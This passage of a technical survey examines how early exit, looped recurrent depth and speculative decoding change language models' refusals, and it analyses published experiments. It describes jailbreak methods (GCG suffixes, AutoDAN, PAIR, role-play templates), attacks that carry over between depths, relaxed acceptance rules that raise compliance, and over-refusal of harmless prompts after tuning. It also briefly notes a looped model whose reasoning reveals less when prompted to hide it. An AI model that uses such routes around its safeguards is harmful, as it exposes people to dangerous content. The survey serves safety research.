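In the most direct test of early exit so far, attacks succeeded less often at shallow exits than on the full-depth model. Either the shallow exits are safer, or they are too weak to write a harmful answer. The lower success rate is surprising because the layer-skipping results suggest that a model needs its later layers to refuse, and early exit runs none of the layers after the exit.

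### Deciding when to exit

CALM, the confidence-based method that Schuster and colleagues developed, outputs a token from the first layer i whose confidence score c_i is at least a threshold λ. It picks the most likely token under p_i, the next-token probabilities after that layer. If no layer before the last reaches λ, the token comes from the last layer.

The researchers tried three confidence scores. The first is the gap between the two highest probabilities, and the second is the similarity between the token's vectors before and after the layer. The third is the output of a small classifier trained to predict whether the layer's top token matches the last layer's. The probability gap usually let the model skip the most layers.

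A wrong token early in a text can affect everything after it, so CALM can also start with a strict threshold and relax it as the text grows. This should help protect refusals, which often depend on the first few tokens. But a layer can be confident and still disagree with the final layer. *LayerSkip* describes a Llama model writing code, where the word "range" was the top prediction by layer 7, stopped being the top prediction somewhere between layers 22 and 26, and then became it again. On a harmful request, a late change like this could determine whether the model refuses or complies.

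Schuster and colleagues guarantee their limit on the average loss of quality by testing candidate values of λ on sample prompts. A provider could in principle use a judge's verdict on harm as the measure of quality. However, the guarantee covers only new prompts from the same distribution as the samples, and attackers' prompts don't come from it. The experiments tested summarization, translation and question answering, but not refusals.

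### Training the exits

Most models need extra training before they can exit early. In *Dynamic layer selection in decoder-only transformers*, Glavas, Chataoui and colleagues (2024) found that pretrained models tolerate layer skipping better than early exit. One likely reason is that the model's final step was trained only on the last layer's output. Wei and colleagues found that further training after pretraining tends to make a model less suited to early exit. That further training usually includes safety training, so early exit may work worst in safety-trained models.

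CALM trains every layer to predict the next token by minimising a weighted average of the layers' losses, L = Σ_i ω_i L_i, with more weight on later layers. *LayerSkip* also trains on the losses of intermediate layers. It randomly drops layers during training, later ones more often, so that the model relies less on the later layers. To exit at layer E, it applies the model's usual final step g to that layer's output, computing g(x_E). This training reduced Llama-2-7B's perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) at layer 16 of 32 from 1,900 to 8.12, compared with about 4.3 at the last layer.

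Both methods change the original model's weights. Jamialahmadi, Kavehzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Balcony*, avoid this by freezing the model and adding one transformer layer and a normalisation step at each exit. If X_j is the output of layer j, the exit computes

X′_j = f(X_j; W′_j)

where W′_j are the exit's own trained weights. The result then goes through the original model's final step. Training minimises

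L = Σ_j KL(p_full ‖ p_j)

where p_full and p_j are the next-token distributions of the full model and of exit j. The KL divergence is zero when the two match, and it grows when the exit gives a low probability to tokens that the full model gives a high one. Each added layer starts as a copy of the model's last layer. With Llama-3-8B, exiting at layer 15 of 32 made generation 1.9 times as fast, while the average score on a set of benchmarks fell from 74.3% to 63.2%.

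### Attacking each exit

Najmuldeen and Mousavi tested Balcony versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, with exits at layers 15, 18 and 21. They attacked each exit and the full model with an optimised-suffix method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). For a harmful request q, a suffix s and a chosen agreeing phrase y*, the search minimises

L_GCG(s) = −log p(y* | q ⊕ s)

where ⊕ joins the request and the suffix. At each step, GCG uses the model's gradients to pick promising token replacements. The researchers ran it for 150 steps on 50 requests from each of two benchmarks.

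| Model and exit | HarmBench, attack success | AdvBench, attack success | HellaSwag, correct | MMLU, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, layer 15 | 4% | 2% | 51.9% | 31.0% |
| Llama-3, layer 18 | 12% | 0% | 58.1% | 61.4% |
| Llama-3, layer 21 | 12% | 12% | 63.5% | 62.6% |
| Llama-3, all 32 layers | 28% | 28% | 79.2% | 62.1% |
| Llama-2, layer 15 | 36% | 46% | 63.0% | 36.9% |
| Llama-2, all 32 layers | 44% | 54% | 76.0% | 40.9% |

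Najmuldeen and Mousavi conclude that shallow exits are consistently more robust than deeper ones, but only the Llama-3 results provide much evidence for this. On HarmBench, the attack on Llama-3 succeeded for 2 of 50 requests at layer 15 and for 14 at full depth. The 95% Wilson intervals (1.1–13.5% and 17.5–41.7%) don't overlap, so the difference is probably real, but the true rate at layer 15 may not be close to zero. At layers 18 and 21, the interval is 5.6–23.8%, which overlaps with the full model's. For Llama-2, the shallowest exit and the full model differed by only four requests on each benchmark, which could easily be due to chance.

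In both models, the attack loss was lower at deeper exits. Llama-3's final loss at layer 15 was about three times as high as at full depth, while its losses at layers 18 and 21 were closer to the full-depth loss. Llama-2's losses at all exits were close together after about 50 steps.

This loss measures only how likely the model is to begin with the agreeing phrase. In Llama-3, the attack seems to have made that opening almost as likely at layers 18 and 21 as at full depth, but it produced less than half as many harmful answers on HarmBench at those layers. The gap in harmful answers may therefore arise after the opening, when the model has to write the actual answer. Even the high loss at layer 15 is ambiguous, because a weak language model gives a low probability to most specific sentences, including agreeing ones.

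### Safety or incapacity

A shallow exit is usefully safer only if it refuses requests that it could have answered. Najmuldeen and Mousavi count both refusals and nonsense as failed attacks. They don't report how the exits respond to harmful requests without a suffix, or how often the exits refuse harmless ones, so we can't tell how much the attack added or whether the exits treat harmful and harmless requests differently. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) measures this difference in looped models by comparing how often they refuse harmful and harmless prompts.

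These models also probably had no safety training. The paper describes the frozen model as "safety-aligned", but it also says that the experiments use "pretrained" Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, which are Meta's names for the versions without chat or safety training. The benchmark scores also suggest that the models were only pretrained. On WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, full-depth Llama-2 scored 69.1%, the same as the pretrained model in Jamialahmadi and colleagues' tests. Yu and colleagues' work on refusal circuits suggests that pretrained models do refuse some harmful requests. But if these models are only pretrained, the experiment can't show whether safety training survives an early exit.

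Llama-3 was less capable at its shallow exits: its HellaSwag score fell from 79.2% at full depth to 51.9% at layer 15. But its MMLU score had almost fully recovered by layer 18, where most attacks still failed. This seems to count against the idea that the model was too weak at that exit to do harm.

MMLU, though, only requires the model to pick one of four options. A harmful answer may take hundreds of tokens, and an error in one can cause errors in later ones. In *LayerSkip*, when an unmodified Llama-2-13B exited halfway through its layers, its MMLU score fell only from 55.2% to 49.2%, but its score on NaturalQuestions, where it had to write the answer, fell from 31.5% to 0.6%. All six of Najmuldeen and Mousavi's capability tests are multiple-choice, so they don't show whether the model could write a set of instructions when exiting at layer 18.

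The researchers repeated these tests with an attack suffix added to each question, and most scores changed little. At Llama-3's layer 15, HellaSwag went from 51.9% to 51.5%. They argue that the suffixes leave capability mostly intact, so damage from the attack can't explain why shallow exits are more robust. That is reasonable, but the scores would also change little if a shallow exit was already too weak to write a harmful answer. The researchers themselves link Llama-3's robustness at shallow exits to how little capability has formed by that depth.

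Najmuldeen and Mousavi's Llama-3 exits also seem unusually weak. On PIQA, a two-option test of everyday physics, their layer-15 exit scored 63.4%, while Jamialahmadi and colleagues' scored 75.0%. The full-depth scores differ by only half a point, so a difference in scoring probably isn't the cause. The two papers also nearly agree on Llama-2's layer-15 exit, with 73.5% and 74.2%. Najmuldeen and Mousavi say that training can't explain the contrast between the two models because both followed the same recipe, but the same recipe can work badly on one model. Jamialahmadi and colleagues released their models, so repeating the attack on their exits would be a useful check.

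Weakness may not be the whole explanation. Llama-3 at layer 21 scores almost the same as Llama-2 at layer 15 on HellaSwag and much better on MMLU, yet HarmBench attacks succeeded 12% of the time against Llama-3 and 36% against Llama-2. This comparison is only suggestive, since full-depth Llama-3 was also harder to attack than full-depth Llama-2.

An early exit could plausibly make a model safer. According to *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (2024), a model's early layers distinguish ethical requests from unethical ones, and jailbreaks disrupt the link between that distinction and the response that forms in the middle layers. *Defending against Jailbreak through Early Exit Generation of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that in early and middle layers, jailbreak prompts look more like plainly harmful prompts than like harmless ones, and it uses early exit as a defence. A model that exits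 before the jailbreak takes effect might therefore refuse. However, the probe results for FlexiDepth showed that a model can hold information about harm and still comply.

The difficulty of writing text matters less when the model only has to choose a label. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) uses confidence-based exits in classification tasks to limit the risk from misleading material in the prompt. Success on these tasks wouldn't show that a model can answer well or refuse reliably when it exits early.

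### Exiting early from an image encoder

Early exit can also happen in a component that doesn't write the answer. *Layer-wise Alignment* (Bachu, Shayegani et al., 2024) studied vision-language models, which take both images and text. In one of these, LLaVA-1.5, a 24-layer image encoder turns the image into vectors. A small network then converts the vectors for a 32-layer language model, which uses them with the text to write a reply. The vectors normally come from the encoder's second-to-last layer.

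The researchers used the output of image encoder layers other than the usual one. The language model still ran all its layers and received the full text of the request, so skipped language model layers couldn't explain any loss of refusals. Each test paired a harmful request with a harmless image, such as a city skyline. In LLaVA-1.5 and two other models, the researchers found examples where the normal model refused but exiting the image encoder early led to a harmful answer.

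The next table gives LLaVA-1.5's results on a test set that combined ten requests with ten images. "After" means after further safety training that the researchers designed for these exits. The last column gives accuracy on ordinary questions about images before that training.

| Encoder layers | Harmful, Llama Guard, before | Harmful, Llama Guard, after | Harmful, human raters, before | Harmful, human raters, after | Image questions, correct |
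|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | 75.38% | 45.15% | 29.54% | 17.50% | 24.80% |
| 9–16 | 70.00% | 47.50% | 55.10% | 20.00% | 47.25% |
| 17–24 | 48.50% | 21.25% | 66.00% | 12.72% | 74.14% |

Llama Guard, an automated judge, rated the earliest exits the most harmful, while human raters found them the least harmful. One reason is that early exits sometimes gave incomplete or incoherent replies. When the model was asked how to make a bomb, its reply at layer 7 was only that it could make one from household items. Llama Guard marked this reply as unsafe, although it gave no real help. At layer 17, the reply began to list materials. The model's inability to give useful answers at the earliest exits probably explains some of the low human ratings there, and an automated judge can hide this by counting empty agreement as harm.

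The human ratings are uncertain. Each of three raters judged 200 answers, spread across several groups of layers before and after training. On a second test set, built from AdvBench requests, the raters scored the middle exits as most harmful, at 83.33%. Llama Guard again scored the earliest exits as most harmful, also at 83.33%.

These averages also don't show how much early exit raises the rate of harmful answers above normal, because the table groups the layer that LLaVA-1.5 normally uses with the rest of layers 17–24 and gives no separate figure for it. The examples of refusals turning into harmful answers are therefore clearer evidence that changing the exit can matter.

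Bachu and colleagues attribute the failures to unfamiliar input. The language model learned to refuse while receiving vectors from one encoder layer, and vectors from other layers may fall outside what that training covered. Replacing the image vectors with random ones would help show whether any unfamiliar input weakens refusals or whether these layers have a specific effect.

Their remedy, L-PPO, trains the language model on vectors from the chosen exit. It adapts a standard reinforcement-learning method, PPO, which makes responses with high rewards more likely while limiting the size of each update. The reward for a response y to request x is

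R = r(x, y) − η · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r is a score from a model trained on human preferences, π is the model in training, π₀ is the original model, and η sets the penalty for moving away from it. The image encoder stays frozen, and training changes only small additions to the language model's weights.

Averaged over all the exits, L-PPO lowered the harmful-answer rate on the ten-by-ten test set from 64.62% to 37.96%, as judged by Llama Guard. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning lowered it only to 55.14%. Accuracy on image questions barely changed (48.73% to 48.23%), and refusals of harmless XSTest questions fell slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%, so the model didn't become safer simply by refusing more of everything. Not every improvement was a clear refusal. At layer 9, the trained model answered a bomb request with "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what you're asking."

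L-PPO trains a model for one exit at a time. The researchers leave training for all exits at once to future work, and warn that it might protect each exit less well or make the model less useful. A provider that switches between exits would therefore need to train for each one and check that training for one doesn't weaken refusals at another.

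## Looped models that repeat the same layers

A looped model that stops early has still run every layer at least once and skips only the remaining repetitions. Stopping early usually makes the Ouro models less safe on plainly harmful requests, but jailbreaks can reverse this effect. In the largest test so far, attacks on an untuned Ouro model succeeded twice as often after four passes as after one.

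### How Ouro repeats its layers and decides when to stop

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, introduced Ouro in two sizes. Let M be the model's whole block of layers and h_0 the vectors for the prompt. Each pass computes

h_t = M(h_{t−1})

and after any pass the model's final step can turn h_t into next-token probabilities. The smaller model has 1.4 billion parameters and 24 layers, so four passes amount to 96 layers of computation. The larger one has 2.6 billion parameters and 48 layers, which makes 192.

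Pretraining penalises Ouro for poor predictions after every pass, so it can answer after any pass. Its answers still improve with more passes. The smaller base model scored 41.21% on MMLU after one pass, 60.43% after two, 66.71% after three and 67.45% after four.

After pass t, Ouro's stopping gate computes λ_t, the probability of stopping there if the model has got that far. The probability of having stopped by pass t is then

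C_t = 1 − (1 − λ_1)(1 − λ_2) … (1 − λ_t)

with C_4 fixed at 1. The model stops at the first pass where C_t reaches a threshold q, which the operator sets. Suppose λ_1 is 0.2 and λ_2 is 0.5. Then C_1 is 0.2 and C_2 is 0.6, so the model stops after two passes if q is 0.5 but continues if q is 0.7.

The gate first learns alongside the rest of the model, which minimises

L = Σ_t p_t ℓ_t − β H(p)

where p_t is the probability of stopping at exactly pass t, ℓ_t is the prediction loss after that pass, and H(p) is larger when the probability is spread over more passes. Without the H term, the last pass would get most of the training, improve further and attract still more weight. The researchers then freeze the model and train the gate alone to continue when another pass would lower the prediction loss by more than about 0.005. Harm plays no part in this target, so nothing teaches the gate to spend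 extra passes on a dangerous request.

### Plain harmful requests

Zhu and colleagues tested Ouro's safety on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 requests in 11 prohibited categories. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5. Both model sizes became safer as the number of passes rose from one to eight, even though training had settled on four passes and general ability declined beyond four. With four passes, the Thinking versions, which had extra reasoning training, had harmfulness rates of 0.9% (1.4B) and 0.3% (2.6B), or about three answers and one answer respectively. HEx-PHI has no harmless requests, so this result alone can't show whether more passes make a model better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones or just make it refuse more.

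In *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models*, Azizi and colleagues sent Ouro 260 harmful and 200 harmless prompts at each depth. Before calculating the rates, they discarded answers with too many repeated phrases or doubled words so that repetitive text would not count as help.

| Model and recurrent depth | Harmful requests, unsafe answers | Harmless requests, refused | GSM8K, correct | Answers to harmful requests kept |
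|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B-Thinking, 1 | 62.2% | 17.3% | 30.8% | 37.7% |
| 1.4B-Thinking, 2 | 20.5% | 6.2% | 69.2% | 99.2% |
| 1.4B-Thinking, 3 | 5.4% | 7.2% | 79.2% | 99.6% |
| 1.4B-Thinking, 4 | 3.8% | 4.6% | 77.5% | 100% |
| 2.6B-Thinking, 1 | 34.4% | 13.3% | 51.7% | 96.2% |
| 2.6B-Thinking, 2 | 5.4% | 6.1% | 78.3% | 100% |
| 2.6B-Thinking, 3 | 3.8% | 6.5% | 78.3% | 100% |
| 2.6B-Thinking, 4 | 3.5% | 5.0% | 80.0% | 100% |

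Halving the smaller model's passes raised its unsafe answers from 10 to 53, while it kept 89% of its mathematics score. An operator who checked only the mathematics score might well decide to halve the passes. Halving the larger model's passes raised its unsafe answers only from 9 to 14. With two passes, the larger model runs 96 layers in total, as many as the smaller one runs with four. Safety may therefore depend on the total amount of computation rather than the fraction of full depth, but two models are too few to tell.

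The paper's main claim is that refusal declines faster than any other ability the researchers measured. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that refusal declines at all. The researchers compared how much of each ability remained at depth 1, measuring refusal as the difference between refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests. Refusal clearly fell further than mathematics in only one of three models.

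Azizi and colleagues also took a second measurement, which doesn't use generated text. They compared the probability the model gave to a sentence agreeing to help with the probability it gave to a refusal. In 1.4B-Thinking, the agreeing sentence was more likely for 40.5% of harmful requests at depth 4 and 77.0% at depth 1. For harmless requests, the figure hardly changed (76.0% and 78.0%). 2.6B-Thinking showed no such effect on this measurement, so the evidence for the larger model comes only from its written answers.

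### Why shallow models stop refusing

Zhu and colleagues thought that shallow models might have trouble recognising harm. They projected the model's vectors for harmful and harmless questions into two dimensions. The two groups moved further apart with more passes, and most unsafe answers came from questions near the boundary between them.

However, Azizi and colleagues' linear probe on 1.4B-Thinking separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.967 after one pass and 0.986 after four. This is compatible with the plot, which shows only the directions in which the vectors vary most, while a probe can find any direction that separates the groups. As with FlexiDepth, the model seems to encode which prompts are harmful but answer them anyway.

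The researchers looked for what was missing by computing a "refusal direction", the average vector for requests the model refused minus the average for requests it answered. The direction after one pass differed a good deal from the direction after four, with a cosine similarity of 0.486 in 1.4B-Thinking and 0.842 in 2.6B-Thinking (1 means identical). The larger model's direction changed less between one pass and four, and that model also kept more of its refusals.

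Removing this direction from the base 1.4B model at full depth cut its refusals of harmful requests from 95% to 13%. In the two Thinking models, refusals fell only from 98% to 75% and from 95% to 89%, so other parts of the computation must support refusal in those models. Adding the direction at depth 1 helped only 1.4B-Thinking refuse selectively. In the other two models, it raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests by similar amounts.

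The stopping gate doesn't compensate for this by giving harmful requests more passes. At the setting that stops earliest, 1.4B-Thinking averaged 2.44 passes on harmful prompts and 2.40 on harmless ones. The gate did help in the base 1.4B model, where it averaged 1.85 passes and kept almost all of the full-depth gap in refusal rates (0.703 against 0.712). A fixed depth with the same average number of passes would have kept a gap of about 0.466. The gate had no such advantage in the Thinking models.

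Azizi and colleagues also removed layers from two ordinary models and found that mathematics suffered before refusal did, the opposite of the order in looped models. They conclude that looped models fail differently. But the comparison is rough, because removing two of Qwen3-1.7B's 28 layers left only 35% of its answers readable. FlexiDepth also showed that an ordinary model can lose refusals while keeping most of its mathematics.

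### Attacks at each depth

Wang and colleagues ran the larger test, which covered the 192 combinations of benchmark, attack method and pair of depths described earlier. Of the attack methods, GCG searched for one suffix that would work across many requests, and AutoDAN evolved a readable prompt for each request by recombining and mutating candidates. PAIR had another language model rewrite the request using a judge's feedback.

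The next table shows averages over benchmarks. Attack results are also averaged over attack methods and the depths that the attacks were built against. SFT is supervised fine-tuning on example answers. DPO is direct preference optimisation, which trains the SFT model further to favour the better of two answers.

| Model | Requests | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
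| 1.4B, untuned | Plain | 25.88% | 39.26% | 26.92% | 24.44% |
| 1.4B, untuned | Attacks | 29.91% | 48.94% | 61.79% | 61.10% |
| 1.4B, SFT | Plain | 37.15% | 8.97% | 6.93% | 31.86% |
| 1.4B, SFT | Attacks | 20.52% | 3.27% | 28.80% | 42.49% |
| 1.4B, DPO | Plain | 33.94% | 6.33% | 4.14% | 26.52% |
| 1.4B, DPO | Attacks | 19.18% | 2.72% | 26.89% | 35.44% |
| 2.6B, untuned | Plain | 41.07% | 21.72% | 29.64% | 28.32% |
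| 2.6B, untuned | Attacks | 48.09% | 70.18% | 72.89% | 71.47% |
| 2.6B, SFT | Plain | 45.13% | 20.14% | 31.55% | 68.76% |
| 2.6B, SFT | Attacks | 34.50% | 42.51% | 62.91% | 43.69% |
| 2.6B, DPO | Plain | 43.88% | 24.64% | 26.59% | 54.30% |
| 2.6B, DPO | Attacks | 33.52% | 47.01% | 61.60% | 37.58% |

The results for the untuned models only partly support the claim that greater depth makes models safer on plain requests. The 1.4B model was about as unsafe at depth 1 as at depth 4, and least safe at depth 2. The 2.6B model was least safe at depth 1 but safest at depth 2.

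Attacks on the untuned 1.4B model succeeded 29.91% of the time at depth 1 and 61.10% at depth 4, which was four and 37 percentage points more often than plain requests did at the same depths. A model that has made one pass may be too weak to follow an elaborate attack prompt, just as a shallow early exit may be too weak to write a harmful answer. Wang and colleagues didn't filter out broken text, so it's hard to tell how much of the low rate at depth 1 is due to this weakness. The model could still write some harmful answers at that depth, since it gave them to a quarter of the plain requests.

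Azizi and colleagues tested simpler jailbreaks and got a different result. When one of their templates asked 2.6B-Thinking to write in character as somebody with no morals, the model gave unsafe answers to 71.7% of harmful requests at depth 4 and 83.0% at depth 1. The two teams used different versions of Ouro, different judges and different requests, and only one team filtered the answers. Any of these differences could matter, as could the use of a fixed template rather than an attack that a program has tuned to the model. An operator can't assume that either end of the depth range is safer.

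### Safety tuning at the last pass only

Standard SFT and DPO calculate their training loss from the model's final output, which in Ouro is the output at depth 4. Every pass uses the same weights, so a change that improves the output at depth 4 also alters the outputs at depths 1 to 3, which the loss doesn't measure. After SFT, the 1.4B model's attack success rate ranged from 3.27% to 28.80% across those three depths. Averaging the DPO loss over all four depths (LoopDPO) did no better overall, which led Wang and colleagues to design their own method, SafeBridge.

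The result at depth 4 is odder. SFT supervised only that depth, yet it raised the 2.6B model's rate of unsafe answers to plain requests there from 28.32% to 68.76%. At depth 4, plain requests even drew unsafe answers more often than attacks did, although attacks drew them most often at depth 3.

The format of the training answers may explain part of this. The SFT data teaches the model to summarize its intended answer, check the summary against a safety policy, and then answer or refuse. The 2.6B DPO model inherits this format, and Wang and colleagues print one example from it. Asked how to steal hospital records, the model at depth 4 outlined the steps, found that the outline broke the policy, and then refused. The HarmBench classifier counted the response as a successful attack.

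Counting such a response as unsafe is fair if users can see the draft, but this failure is different from never trying to refuse. The classifier also processed at most 512 tokens, so it may have missed some later refusals. The paper doesn't separate harmful drafts from harmful final answers, so the figures for depth 4 are a poor guide to how often the model's final answer is harmful.

DPO often rewarded the model for preferring one harmful answer to another, because both answers were unsafe in 32,656 of its 73,907 training pairs.

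The tuned models may also be less robust than their lower attack success rates suggest. Wang and colleagues built one collection of attacks for each model size and reused it on every tuned version, so at most one version of each size, presumably the untuned one, faced attacks built against it. Attacks built against the tuned models might succeed more often.

### False refusals at depth 2

After SFT, only 3.27% of attacks on the 1.4B model succeeded at depth 2, but the model also refused 62.8% of XSTest's harmless questions at that depth, compared with 1.2% at depth 4. Before tuning, it refused 7.6% to 14.4% of these questions, depending on the depth. After DPO, the refusal rates were similar to those after SFT, at 63.2% for depth 2 and 1.6% for depth 4.

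Refusing many harmless questions didn't always protect a model from attacks. After SFT, the 2.6B model refused 41.6% of the harmless questions at depth 2, yet 42.51% of attacks still succeeded at that depth. The smaller model refused only 7.81% of prompts at depth 2 on OR-Bench-Hard, a larger set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

The contrast with depth 4 may be somewhat exaggerated, because Wang and colleagues limited each answer to 128 tokens in this test. A model that drafts before it refuses could easily reach that limit first, and its refusal would not be counted.

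Azizi and colleagues found the same side effect with different training data. They tuned the base 1.4B model on refusals and ordinary answers, again computing the loss only at the last pass. Unsafe answers fell to about 1% at every depth, but the model refused 86.5% of harmless requests at depth 1, 44.9% at depth 2 and 23.6% at depth 4. The untuned model had refused 40.0%, 15.1% and 15.0% at the same depths. Tuning at one depth evidently made the model more likely to refuse at shallower depths, whether or not the request was harmful.

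### Attacks that carry over between depths

An attacker may not know how many passes the provider runs, but this is only a small obstacle. GCG suffixes succeeded against the untuned 1.4B model 74.14% of the time at the depth they were built for and 54.58% at other depths. The success rate of AutoDAN's prompts fell less, from 49.60% to 43.77%, and it barely changed against the 2.6B model (51.62% and 51.49%).

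The depths share their weights and much of their computation. A model running three passes first does everything it would do in two, so a suffix that pushes the vectors towards agreement by the second pass also affects the input to the third.

Attacks built for one depth can even succeed more often at another depth than attacks built for that depth. In the 2.6B model after DPO, attacks built for depth 2 succeeded 66.24% of the time at depth 3, compared with 63.18% for those built for depth 3. Testing each depth only with its own attacks can therefore miss the worst case. The result doesn't show that depth 2 is especially good for building attacks, because the difference is only about three percentage points, Wang and colleagues give no interval for it, and neither set of attacks was likely built against the DPO version. One search may have found better prompts than the other.

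The paper also pools the attacks, counting a request as broken if any of the four versions built for different depths succeeds. With PAIR, pooling raised the success rate against the 2.6B DPO model from 52.79%, when each attack was used only at the depth it was built for, to 87.22%. Part of that increase comes from having four tries. The paper doesn't include a comparison with four separate searches against a single depth, which would show how much the variety of depths contributes.

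### Larger models and other designs

The published tests cover very small models, and the results for Ouro's two sizes show no clear trend. Azizi and colleagues found that 2.6B-Thinking kept more of its refusals at low depth than 1.4B-Thinking did. In Wang and colleagues' test, however, the untuned 2.6B model was easier to attack than the 1.4B model at every depth. The larger model began as a copy of the smaller one with its layers duplicated, so the two differ in number of layers as well as size.

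Ouro's training is another limit. Zhu and colleagues list mathematics, code, science and conversation as the fine-tuning data for the Thinking versions, with no separate safety category. They also tried reinforcement learning, without significant gains. A commercial model would normally get far more safety training, which could make its refusals more robust at every depth or could leave them uneven across depths, as SFT and DPO did in Ouro.

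Results from Huginn, a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters, suggest that the problem isn't limited to Ouro. Huginn repeats only a middle block of layers, an average of 32 times during training. The released model distinguished only weakly between harmful and harmless requests, so Azizi and colleagues first gave it safety training at the last pass. It then gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of harmful requests at depth 32, 4.0% at depth 8 and 19.4% at depth 4. Removing three quarters of the passes therefore made Huginn only slightly less safe, while removing half made 1.4B-Thinking substantially less safe.

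*Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models that reason in internal vectors instead of written text. Adding five adversarial tokens to GSM8K problems cut one such model's accuracy from 56.00% to 3.89%, while a small Llama that wrote out its reasoning fell from 40.67% to 25.33%. The attacks were designed to cause wrong answers, not harmful ones, and none of the models was looped. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) tested the looped model Ouro with up to eight passes. On some tasks, its written reasoning revealed less about what had determined the answer with more passes, mainly when the prompt told the model to hide it.

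Frontier models may already use looping. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, covers reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped model. The forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) offers a guess of three or four passes, about as many as Ouro makes. No one appears to have published a test of Astra's refusals at different numbers of passes, and outsiders couldn't run one without control over that number.

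## Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding is the only method covered here with a proof that refusals stay the same, however unsafe the draft model is. The proof depends on the rule for accepting drafted tokens, which some software relaxes to gain speed. An unsafe draft model can then make harmful answers more common. Theory predicts that the draft model has no influence at temperature zero, and a test at that setting found none.

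### How the target checks a draft

Let p be the target model's next-token distribution and q the draft model's. One step of the algorithm in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* goes as follows:

1. The draft model writes a few tokens, say five, sampling each from q.
2. The target model processes all five in a single pass, which gives p at each of their positions and at the next one.
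3. Working from left to right, the software accepts each drafted token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)).
4. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement from the positive part of p − q, rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 1.
5. If it accepts all five, it draws a sixth token from p.

Every pass through the target model yields at least one token. If the software accepts each drafted token 80% of the time, drafts of five tokens yield an average of about 3.7 tokens per pass. In the original experiments, a draft model with 77 million parameters made an 11-billion-parameter target 2.3 to 3.4 times as fast at translation and summarization.

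### Why the draft can't change the refusal rate

A token x can enter the text in two ways. In the first, the draft proposes it and the software accepts it, which happens with probability

q(x) · min(1, p(x)/q(x)) = min(p(x), q(x))

Let β be the sum of min(p(x), q(x)) over all tokens, which is the total probability of acceptance. In the second way, the software rejects the proposal, with probability 1 − β, and then draws x as the replacement. The positive part of p − q at x equals p(x) − min(p(x), q(x)). Over all tokens this adds up to 1 − β, so the rescaling divides by 1 − β. Adding the two ways together gives

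min(p(x), q(x)) + (1 − β) · [p(x) − min(p(x), q(x))] / (1 − β) = p(x)

The output distribution doesn't depend on the draft model's distribution. *A Theoretical Perspective for Speculative Decoding Algorithm* (2024) extends the proof from one token to whole sequences. Each new token follows the target model's distribution given the text before it, so the complete answer does too.

Suppose a harmful request leaves only two possible next tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a harmful answer. The target refuses with probability 0.9 and the draft with probability 0.2. The draft proposes the refusal token 20% of the time, and the software always accepts it. The draft proposes the harmful token 80% of the time, and the software accepts it with probability 0.1/0.8, or one time in eight, so the harmful answer begins 10% of the time. In the remaining 70% of cases, the software rejects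 the harmful token and replaces it with the refusal token, the only one that is more probable under the target than under the draft. Refusals add up to 20% + 70% = 90%, the same as for the target alone. The unsafe draft only slows generation, since the software accepts just 30% of its proposals.

### Drafting from the model's own layers

The proof also covers drafts from the target's early layers, as in *LayerSkip*, even if those layers would refuse less reliably on their own. Other methods draft from the target's last layer. *Medusa* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2024) attaches small prediction heads to it, each of which guesses a token further ahead. EAGLE uses a small draft network that reads the target's internal vectors. Both methods preserve the target's distribution if they use the exact acceptance rule.

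The target in the proof is whichever model does the checking, and some of these methods retrain that model. *LayerSkip* retrains it, as does the faster of Medusa's two versions. The other version leaves the original weights frozen. If retraining weakens refusals, speculative decoding will reproduce the weakened model's behavior. Cai and colleagues tested the retrained Medusa models on MT-Bench, which measures conversation quality but not refusals, and scores changed by at most 0.14 points out of 10.

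### Relaxed acceptance rules

Exact acceptance rejects many usable tokens, so developers have tried looser rules. The smallest change is to draw the replacement for a rejected token from p instead of from the positive part of p − q. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) describes this variant as widely used. In the example, it raises compliance from 10% to 17%, because the harmful answer now has another 10% chance of being drawn in the 70% of cases that end in rejection.

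*Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* also describes *lenience*, which multiplies q(x) by a number l below 1 before comparing it with p(x). No token can then appear with more than 1/l times its probability under the target. With l = 0.1, the speed-up on translation rose from 2.5 to 5 times. The researchers point out that extremely rare tokens stay extremely rare, which gives some protection if the model almost never complies, but a tenfold cap gives none if it complies 10% of the time.

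*Typical acceptance*, which Cai and colleagues introduced with Medusa, accepts a drafted token if

p(x) > min(ε, δ · e^(−H(p)))

where ε and δ are fixed thresholds and H(p) is the entropy of the target's distribution, which is higher when the probability is spread over more tokens. The draft's own probabilities play no part. As *When Is a Draft Accepted?* (2026) notes, the right-hand side is a constant for any given p, so a token either always passes or never does.

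Suppose ε = 0.09 and δ = 0.3. These values are realistic, since Cai and colleagues tested ε from 0.01 to 0.25 and set δ to the square root of ε, as did *Hydra* (2024), a later version of Medusa. In the example, H(p) is about 0.33 and the second term is about 0.22, so the threshold is 0.09. The complying token has probability 0.1 under the target, so it passes every time the draft proposes it, and compliance rises from 10% to the draft's 80%.

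The next table shows each rule applied to this example and to a safer target model that complies 5% of the time. The draft model complies 80% of the time in both cases.

| Acceptance rule | Compliance, 10% target | Compliance, 5% target |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 10% | 5% |
| Replacement drawn from p | 17% | 8.75% |
| Lenience, l = 0.5 | 20% | 10% |
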